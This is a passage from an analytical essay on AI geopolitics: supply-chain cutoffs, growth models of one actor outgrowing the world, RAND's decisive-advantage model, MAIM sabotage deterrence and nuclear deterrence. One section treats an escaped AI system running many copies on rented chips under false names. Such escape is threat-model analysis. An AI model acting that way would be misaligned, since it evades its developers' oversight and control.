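In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supply of everything from minerals to finished AI systems. Its first members included Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Singapore, and Qatar and India joined early in 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing the declaration. With Qatar and the United States, the group has most of the world's helium, and South Korean and American companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. But the group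 cannot yet replace China's rare-earth refineries.

The declaration does not bind its members to withhold anything, unlike the Treaty of Chaumont, which specified what each ally owed against Napoleon. Membership does not guarantee equal treatment either. Less than a year after Singapore joined, the United States added it to the list of countries that need licences for AI chips because buyers there might pass the chips on. Farrell and Newman thought the United States would most plausibly lose its control of hubs by losing its allies, who own many of the hubs or could build their own.

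If the single actor were the United States, a coalition against it would be harder to organise, because the countries best able to restrain it would be among those with the most to lose by trying. ASML, TSMC and the largest memory makers are all foreign, and together their home countries could stop American companies from getting new AI chips. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts.

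### What a cutoff would do

A cutoff can stop an actor, slow its growth for years, or merely tax it by raising its costs. The likely result depends on the input and on who the actor is:

| Input withheld | Large state | Firm | AI system without territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Tax | Stop, if its hosts agree | Stop, if its hosts find it |
| New advanced chips | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Rare earths, gallium, germanium | Slow, except China | Slow, through its suppliers | Little direct effect |
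| Quartz and helium | Tax | Tax, through its suppliers | Little direct effect |

A large state is the hardest to stop, because it can generate electricity, protect its data centres and order its companies to pay for substitutes. China is vulnerable mainly to losing access to chips, and the United States to losing access to minerals and chips made abroad. Each can retaliate against the other, which may be why neither has attempted a complete cutoff. A smaller state that imports most of these inputs and controls no hub would be much easier to restrain.

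A firm is much weaker than a state because it is subject to a government's laws. That government could cut off its electricity or seize its data centres within a day, and its suppliers could refuse to sell it new chips. A mineral embargo would work poorly against a single firm because AI companies buy finished chips. The embargo would have to target the chipmakers, which would hurt all their other customers, including members of the coalition.

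An AI system that escaped its developer would own no mines or power stations and could not be blockaded like a country. It would need to run on other people's chips, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did until somebody ended their runs. A ban on new chips would limit the system's growth only if the ban also covered rented chips, but the American rule of November 2026 concerns companies from particular countries.

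Even a small amount of rented hardware could run many copies of an AI system. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level system would need about 10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 performs nearly 10¹⁵, enough for about ten copies, so 750 H100s could run about 7,500 copies. That is more than ten times the number of agents in the attack on Hugging Face. A real system might need far more hardware. But if his figure is roughly right, data centres would need to check much smaller customers than the present rule is designed to catch, and to recognise an AI system renting under several false names.

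## Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader that can buy everything it needs may never face a blockade. It could trade with other countries, threaten none of them and grow faster than they do, until it produced nearly all of the world's output. The others would still own their mines, factories and armies, but premise 2, that together they hold more than the single actor, would no longer be true.

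### How a lead could widen by itself

Output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for about 150 years. But over the past 10,000 years, growth in world output has sped up greatly, as Davidson explained in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For most of that time, higher output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output again. This loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AGI and robots could restore it, because a country could spend its output on building more workers.

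Davidson applied this idea to rivalry between countries in his 2025 essay for Forethought. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is instead proportional to its output, so larger economies grow faster. Output after t years is then

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k sets how strongly growth depends on size. Suppose that world output is 100, k is 0.001 per year, and a leader with 60 faces a single rival with 40. The leader starts by growing at 6% a year and the rival at 4%. If they neither trade nor copy each other, the gap widens slowly at first and then very quickly:

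| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later, the formula gives the leader infinite output. That is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then. The argument depends only on a period of very fast growth before that limit.

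The rival in this example reaches an output of 60 after eight years and four months, and then repeats the leader's growth with a constant delay. The gap in output still widens, because an economy grows more and more in eight years. If the leader is L years ahead and output doubles every D years, the leader produces 2^(L/D) times as much as the rival.

Davidson gives the example of a leader whose economy is 50% larger than the follower's. At 3% growth, this puts it 14 years ahead. If both countries later sped up in the same way, a 14-year lead would give these results:

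| Growth rate both eventually reach | Output doubles every | Leader's output compared with the follower's | Leader's share of their total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.5 times | 60% |
| 18% | 4.2 years | 10 times | 91% |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 39 times | 98% |
| 41% | 2 years | 128 times | 99% |

Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts. Daron Acemoglu expects a modest boost from AI. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a scenario in which growth rises from about 2% to 18% a year as machines take over all work within two decades. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks growth could reach 30% or more by the end of this decade.

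If Acemoglu is right, no country will outgrow the world in this way. But a lead could matter even if growth stayed below 30% a year, the level Davidson called explosive in 2021. At 18%, a 14-year lead would make one economy ten times as large as another.

But fourteen years is a very long lead in AI. A leader only six months ahead would need output to double about every four weeks to reach 99% of the two countries' total. Davidson finds it plausible that machines could eventually double both cognitive work and physical infrastructure within weeks, but this requires robots as well as software. In their survey of research on growth and AI, Trammell and Korinek describe slower progress in robotics than in cognitive tasks.

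### Trade and the 50% threshold

Davidson argues that the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, should grow fastest, because countries that trade freely share the benefits of a larger economy. An ordinary trade agreement among other countries could therefore constrain the leader.

Suppose the leader starts with 30 and faces seven separate economies of 10 each. With the same k as before, the leader grows at 3% a year at first and the others at 1%. After 30 years, the leader produces 300 and the others about 14 each, so the leader has 75% of world output. If the seven instead trade as one bloc of 70, the bloc grows at 7% a year at first. After 14 years, it produces 3,500 and the leader 52, which is less than 2% of the total.

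A trading coalition should be easier to hold together than a military one, because its members profit from trade immediately and don't have to risk a war. They may not even intend to restrain the leader. But the equation treats a bloc as a single economy in which goods and ideas move freely, and real trade is much less free than that.

The leader could also try to win over the members one at a time, as the strong player did in the experiment at Wuhan. Davidson doubts this would work for a leader with less than half of world output. If the leader stopped trading with the bloc, the leader's share of world output would shrink towards zero, so it could not demand very good terms. He adds that the United States has not gained a majority of world output through trade in the past hundred years.

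Once the leader has more than half, the positions reverse. It can refuse to trade and still outgrow everyone else, so other countries may have to accept terms that preserve its lead. The same threshold appeared in Taylor's game of picking the most popular number.

Davidson thinks the United States could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the US share would rise from about a quarter to about 73%. The same relative growth would take China from about a fifth to two-thirds. Britain's rise is only limited support for expecting this, since it took four centuries, started from a very small share and never came close to half.

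The United States and its allies already have a narrow majority. Davidson's rough figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia. These add up to 50.5%, so losing any one member would take the bloc below half. A few other friendly countries would add a little more, but the plan would still depend on many governments staying together, which is the weakness of any coalition.

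### The cost of cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would hurt itself badly. Davidson replies that it would hurt the others too. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. The leader might only need to threaten to stop trading. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

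He thinks a leader might accept the loss because it would be brief. An economy whose output doubled every year would recover from a two-thirds fall in about 19 months. If its output doubled every week, it would recover in 11 days.

This works only if growth is already very fast when trade stops. In Davidson's equation, smaller economies grow more slowly, so an early cutoff would delay the leader's rise. If the two outputs fell from 60 and 40 to 20 and 13 at the start, the leader would need 45 years instead of 15 to reach 86% of the total. It could shorten the delay by quickly rebuilding the industries it had lost, but the history of chipmaking machines suggests this would be hard without much better AI. A leader would therefore do better to keep trading until growth had sped up, which would give other countries more time to learn from the leader.

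The losses might also be unequal. Suppose the leader's output falls by two-thirds, from 60 to 20, while the others' falls by only one-third, from 40 to 27. The others then produce the majority of output and outgrow the leader. This is a real danger for the United States, because it depends on foreign companies for advanced chips.

### How quickly others could copy the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques to others. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover. Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt existing technology.

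*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between a leader and a follower, and distinguishes two ways of measuring the lead. Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead. The two are equal in Davidson's equation because the follower has to repeat every step. With diffusion, a follower 12 months behind might need only four months to catch up, and catch-up time is the measure of how safe the leader's position is.

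AI techniques are hard to keep secret. Davidson points out that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, a published graph made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, customers can use the model's answers to train their own. Buyers of a robot or a chip can take it apart to see how it works. Rivals can also steal secrets by spying or hacking.

Trade would spread physical technology even further. Suppose American AI systems can do any amount of thinking, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are elsewhere. American companies would then earn the most by selling their AI's advice to manufacturers abroad, for example in Germany, who would use it to build better robots there. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. A single American company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the profit. If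 several companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of it. The German government could tax the production in either case.

The American government could forbid such sales, but this would cost its companies a lot of money and might drive customers to Chinese AI. Many Americans would also object to making themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the world only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks the most likely version is a group of democracies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it.

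The leader's growth also depends on how widely AI spreads through its own economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology widely through their economies, whether or not they had invented it. On this view, a follower with good engineers and flexible companies could gain more from AI than the country that developed it. Those who expect faster change reply that very capable AI could remove the obstacles to its own use, for instance by redesigning a factory to make use of it. If so, Ding's examples would be a poor guide to what happens after AGI.

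### Kokotajlo's case for a small leader

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Davidson greatly overestimates diffusion. He argues that even a small country, perhaps Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough lead when AI began to improve itself rapidly. He is confident that a lead of years would be enough, and thinks a lead of months might be.

His main argument is that AI could advance the leader's technology faster than people can leak secrets, take products apart and build copies. At 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. By the time foreign engineers understood a new machine, it would be obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving no human employees to recruit.

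Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since someone who copies a machine starts with more clues than its inventor had. But he was assuming that other countries would have or could rent strong AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that for several months only the leader would have superintelligence.

Davidson then conceded that Germany could well be unable to keep up by using Chinese AI that was six months behind. He estimated that at the pace described in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter. But he expects rapid gains from better software to run out eventually. Other countries would then soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if robots and factories still needed years to spread. Kokotajlo expects factories to multiply before the software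 gains end, so the leader would have more than half of the useful economy by the time others had similar AI.

Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much bargaining power ASML's monopoly would give it. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the profits from any AI company that needed its help, because ASML could wait six months and work with the second-best company instead. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent AI could buy ASML, steal its data or pay its suppliers to work for the leading company. Davidson doubted this would be quick, because ASML keeps much of its knowledge offline or in its employees' heads, and its factories took many years of its suppliers' output to build.

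Kokotajlo's better point is that ASML is unusual. Most things a leader would need, such as metals, motors and factory labour, have many sellers, who would find it much harder to stay united in refusing to sell. The same weakness defeated the 1973 oil embargo, and a leader could exploit it without superhuman persuasion.

His example also shows how much the outcome depends on resources. He first imagined Israel with a six-month lead and 5% of the world's compute, competing with a United States that had more than ten times as much. He withdrew this version because he thought the Americans would catch up quickly. In the next version he assumed that they needed another six months, and admitted that the set-up was unlikely. His general claim also requires that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strict embargo on it, although he is not sure an embargo would work. So even on his view, the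 leader outgrows the world only if other countries do not unite against it in time.

### Whether the winners would split again

A majority that outgrows everyone else sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that no one form the first bloc.

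Davidson gives several reasons why they might start anyway. Some people do take such risks, for example by staging coups. A bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, might expect that no smaller group within it would find an equally strong reason to break away. AI might help the bloc's members make promises they cannot later break. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from seceding. Davidson finds the arguments from ideology and government the most convincing.

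In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of ruling coalitions, fear of a later split would protect only some people. If 100 people had roughly equal power, a group of 51 would be unstable, but a group of 63 would be stable. The fear would therefore add 12 people to the winning side and leave 37 outside.

Real blocs are less equal. In Davidson's figures, the United States has 25% of world output and its listed allies have 25.5% between them. If AI raised American output even slightly faster than theirs, the United States would come to produce more than half of the bloc's output. It could then outgrow its allies after the bloc had outgrown everyone else. Allies who thought ahead would want a share of the AI industry, or at least a guarantee that they could keep using its best models.

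### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that output could rise by a factor of a billion if a country could build solar collectors throughout the solar system and raw materials did not run short. Whoever controlled most of the sun's energy would have an enormous lead over anyone who stayed on Earth.

Davidson leaves open whether a country could gain a larger share of the resources in space than its share of world output. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw that letting it take the rest would leave them at its mercy. It could claim more if the first to arrive could keep others out, or if it convinced other countries that it would respect their independence on Earth.

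A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, even if it took only a share proportional to its output. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, others will gradually catch up and its share will fall. But if it claims 90% of the solar system while it is still ahead, catching up will no longer help the others much, because most of the resources will already be taken. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but a country that had already outgrown the others would have little reason to fear legal action.

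A coalition would have to act before the leader had claimed these resources. Until then, even a very large lead can disappear as the leader's technology spreads. Once the leader has the resources, the others could match its technology completely and still be much weaker.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson thinks it is unlikely, but surprisingly plausible, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before its rivals and then buying most of the world's chips. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people, the company would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive work.

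The company would still lack factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output, and no company could buy that much. The company would have to build machines that build more machines before a rival developed similar AI.

He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion by the end, more than everyone else has. If it doubles once a year, which is Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company has only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, so he bet against the company.

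He later became less sure. In a note added to the essay, he wrote that the calculation should start when the rapid improvement in AI software ends, not when AGI arrives. By then the company's AI would be much more capable, so its robots might multiply faster. In a discussion of the essay, he described what might be the most plausible case: a lead of about six months, $250 billion of capital, and robots that double about once a month at first and then faster. To reach $400 trillion in six months, they would have to double every 17 days on average, and he still thought they probably wouldn't.

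A company has one advantage over a country, in that a single management can refuse any sale that would help competitors catch up. Its serious disadvantage is that it operates under a government that could tax it, break it up or take over its factories, and that would have strong national security reasons to do so. The company would have to keep that government from acting while it built an industry larger than the rest of the country's economy. Unless the government supported it, this seems harder than one would expect from the arithmetic alone.

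### RAND's model of a lasting lead

Davidson's equation leaves out copying, so it cannot show whether copying would be enough to stop a leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for the research organisation RAND that includes copying. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its early lead, so that no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time.

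The term does not imply that the leader can give orders to anyone. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither, because both have nuclear weapons. The American think tank CNAS (2026) likewise argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, and might not always succeed.

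Sytsma's model tracks several gaps between a leading bloc and a following one:

- Technology: how good each bloc's AI is.
- Deployment: how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy.
- Hardware: how much computing infrastructure each has to run it on.
- Capital: how many other machines and buildings each has.

Together these gaps determine the gap in income. Each can shrink by itself, for instance when the follower copies the leader's technology. But they also reinforce one another, because better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware.

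The simplest version has enough hardware for everyone and leaves only the gaps in technology, x, and deployment, z. After the leader's initial head start has ended, they change at these rates:

- Technology gap: λx·x + β·z
- Deployment gap: ρ·x + λz·z

A negative λx means that copying shrinks the technology gap, and a negative λz means that it shrinks the deployment gap. β measures how much using AI improves it, and ρ measures how much improving AI increases its use. If λx and λz are both negative, the lead fades when λx × λz is greater than β × ρ.

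Suppose that λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap alone would shrink by about a fifth a year, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is smaller than 0.04, so the lead fades. But if both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and the lead widens, even though the follower keeps copying. Diffusion therefore protects a follower only if it is faster than the leader's learning from using its own AI.

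If λx is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, and the technology gap widens on its own. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion. In this model, a shortage of hardware can slow the leader, but it can also protect the leader's position, because a richer leader can afford to build more data centres than the follower.

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random. Every value within a chosen range was equally likely. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to the leader's success. These were the results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts:

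| Head start | Investment | Lead fades | Lead widens, but less than hundredfold | Hundredfold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of runs however long the head start was, because whether a lead fades depends on the feedback and not on its initial size. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger in runs where it would have widened anyway. In the middle group, the leader fell well short of dominance and was on average only about 30% richer than the follower after 20 years.

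Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The stronger of two policies, which the report calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips, slows its research and makes it harder to turn income into new hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, tries to keep other markets from using the leader's AI. The table gives the share of runs in which the most forceful version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap:

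| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap during an intelligence explosion, it delayed the gap by only 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial that began while the gap was still small prevented about a quarter of these hundredfold gaps.

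These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, −0.30 to 0.50, and are not probabilities of real-world outcomes. Positive values make up five-eighths of that range, so about 62.5% of the runs had an intelligence explosion. All of these runs diverged, and about 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap. Only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion reached that gap. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is impossible, the relevant figure is therefore 5% and not 50%. If the range had ended at 0.10, the lead would have faded in about 40% of runs instead of 20%.

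To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the technology gap, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain despite copying. The last two figures are guesses, and halving either would halve the limit.

The results for denial also depend on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy to be. The strongest version lowers λx by 0.06, which makes little difference when λx is 0.3, so it is not surprising that denial usually failed against an intelligence explosion. This result would not apply to a policy that shut down the leader's AI research. The 92.8% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it is based on only the 80 or so runs in which a hundredfold gap arose without an explosion.

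Sytsma's model has only two blocs, which is its most important limitation for the argument about coalitions. The follower cannot gain an ally, the leader cannot lose one, and the two do not trade goods with each other. Under Davidson's equation, seven economies of size 10 lose to a leader of size 30 if they stay separate, but easily outgrow it if they form one trading bloc. Sytsma's model takes the blocs as already formed, so it can suggest how a contest between two fixed sides might go, but not how large each side would be.

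## Stopping a leader before it is out of reach

In Sytsma's model, policies to slow a leader usually failed against an intelligence explosion if they began only once the leader was five times as rich. A state that expects this has good reason to act early, while it can still do serious damage.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the research organisation the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their plan, a state that saw a dangerous project would start with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical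 attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The other side could back down at any stage.

The argument applies whether or not the leader can control its AI. An obedient superintelligence might let the leader disarm everyone else, while one that escaped could endanger every country. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that even the leader's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control over the AI.

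The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. But MAIM relies on striking first, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Unlike Iran, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

For MAIM to work, rivals must detect the bid in time, sabotage must succeed, and the conflict must not escalate out of control. Critics have challenged all three assumptions.

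### Seeing the bid in time

Hendrycks has suggested a red line that would provoke sabotage if crossed: a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this leaves very little time to respond. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For instance, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose to about a quarter within six months. It is hard to say when a foreign government should have intervened, and that government would have had to trust the company's figures or get better ones through espionage.

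Jason Ross Arnold gives further reasons for doubt in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but they can easily miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Research is also spread across many sites. A spy who can see a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival will try to keep all spies out.

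A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. It might also overlook a new kind of model and do nothing. Arnold fears that governments will attack on weak evidence because missing a real bid could be fatal. Each government would have another reason to attack first if it knew that its rivals were reasoning the same way.

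Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give automated research months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks it would answer with force, yet no rival has shut down its power grid. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, but a government would first have to work out whether anyone's AI research had crossed the line.

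Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. Abecassis thinks this is circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections. Ordinary spying might be enough to get started, but only if both sides were good at it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that such a balance is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it.

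### Whether sabotage would work

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, AI projects are currently easy targets. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and they depend on a fragile supply chain for their chips.

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. If someone spoils a training run, developers can return to an earlier version of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the war games Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both kept making progress. Missiles would do more damage, but the political scientist Michael Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*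 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

A delay might be enough to prevent dominance. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month setback brings it level with its rival. But a delay would not satisfy those who fear that superintelligence will escape human control, because two countries that slow each other down may still both build it.

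Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. If a project costs $1 trillion, success is worth $100 trillion, and sabotage works nine times in ten, the project is still worth $10 trillion on average, ten times its cost. Sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time to make it a bad investment. A cautious government might refuse a gamble that usually fails, but one that feared its rival would otherwise win would probably take it.

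The threat would be more powerful if it included punishment beyond the loss of the project, such as attacks on other industries. Abecassis warns that this would also make it much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. The state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and might avoid the research methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it protected everything and refused to negotiate, others would know it was hostile. But a state that merely feared sabotage would protect its data centres too.

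Such protection could also make a conflict worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. MAIM therefore works best if countries deliberately leave their most valuable AI projects vulnerable. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists two policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence: building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity.

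### Whether the conflict would stay limited

Mazarr argues that MAIM contradicts the lesson of the Cold War, when peace lasted because neither side could gain by attacking first. In his view, MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first at any time. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the fear of retaliation restrains a nuclear power. The smallest gain that would justify a first strike is

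V = [I + (1 − p)D]/p

where I is the cost of the strike, D is the damage from retaliation, and p is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy. If I is 1 and D is 100, the results are:

| Chance of disarming the enemy | Smallest gain that justifies a strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

The paper argues that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, so fear of retaliation would no longer restrain the winner and waiting would not make anyone safer. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner would dominate the loser completely. If the loser's nuclear weapons still worked, the winner would have to fear retaliation.

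According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the danger comes from the race for superintelligence and would be worse without MAIM. States would still be afraid but would have no agreed way to warn each other. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might start a war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. This is a reasonable fear, given that Japan decided to attack in 1941 while it still had oil.

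Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend resilience over trying to win the race or hold others back. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields long before others, so that no country suddenly gains an absolute advantage. If he is wrong, the same protection could shelter a project that the rest of the world urgently needed to stop.

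Delaney estimated the chance that MAIM would slow AI development, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

- China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70%).
- If so, it sabotages American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States gives way to avoid a world war (60%).

Together these give MAIM about a 25% chance of success. Raising all three figures by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering them by ten gives 15%. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that MAIM could easily fail even if each step is more likely than not to succeed.

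### Nuclear weapons as a floor

Even if sabotage failed, a leader might not be able to dominate a country with nuclear weapons. A weaker state does not have to match the leader's economy or its AI if it can still destroy the leader's cities. Luisa Rodriguez says AI's effect on nuclear deterrence may be the most important question in geopolitics. To escape retaliation, a leader would probably need some combination of destroying a rival's weapons, shooting down its missiles and stopping it from giving the order to launch.

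Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy because they hide in the ocean. AI could detect patterns that people would miss in data from sonar, satellites and underwater drones, but someone would first have to build enough sensors and put them in the right places. The submarine's owner could also use AI, for instance to control decoys. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, reports the researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may make deception easier and so let nuclear deterrence survive.

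Finding most of the submarines would not be enough, because a single survivor might carry dozens of warheads. If a rival had five at sea and the leader had a 90% chance of finding each one, the leader would have only a 59% chance of finding all five.

Submarines take a long time to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the American Columbia class. Construction of the first submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If, in the 2030s, AI revealed a weakness in these submarines, the navy might have no quick way to fix it.

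Shooting down missiles is mainly an industrial problem. In 2025 the United States had 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, too few to stop a large attack. According to Amadori and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Rivals would probably notice factories on that scale and could respond with decoys, more warheads or weapons that fly too low for the interceptors to hit.

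A first strike and missile interceptors could together prevent most retaliation even if neither worked perfectly. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, by common estimates. If a first strike destroyed 95% of them and interceptors stopped 90% of the rest, about three would get through. Most governments would not accept losing three cities in order to dominate the world, but a ruthless dictator might.

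The leader could also try to stop a rival from ordering a launch. Delaney points out that states can keep their nuclear command systems off the internet, though Stuxnet reached an Iranian plant that had no internet connection. Even if the leader cut off the rival's government, that may not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government has been destroyed. Delaney also considers tiny drones that block missile launchers and thinks dozens of warheads might survive such an attack.

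Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could undermine it. Both may be right, because a leader only months ahead in software would still lack the sensors and interceptors needed to counter nuclear weapons, while one whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's could afford to build them. Nuclear weapons therefore seem likely to protect weaker states for several years, but perhaps not permanently.

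A state that feared it was about to lose its deterrent might prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. Either step would make the state harder to disarm, but would also increase the risk of nuclear war by mistake.

The protection that nuclear weapons offer is also limited. Only nine states have them, and they best deter invasion or nuclear attack. A government could not convincingly threaten a nuclear war that would destroy it too just because a rival was growing too fast or putting solar collectors in space, so nuclear weapons do little to stop a leader from outgrowing everyone else.

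### What middle powers can do

Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a leading AI company, but some could still help stop a leader by working together. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as one that has no leading developer but influences how people use AI. It might be a large market, write laws that its neighbours copy, or have a say in international negotiations. A few also make essential equipment, such as the chipmaking machines built in the Netherlands.

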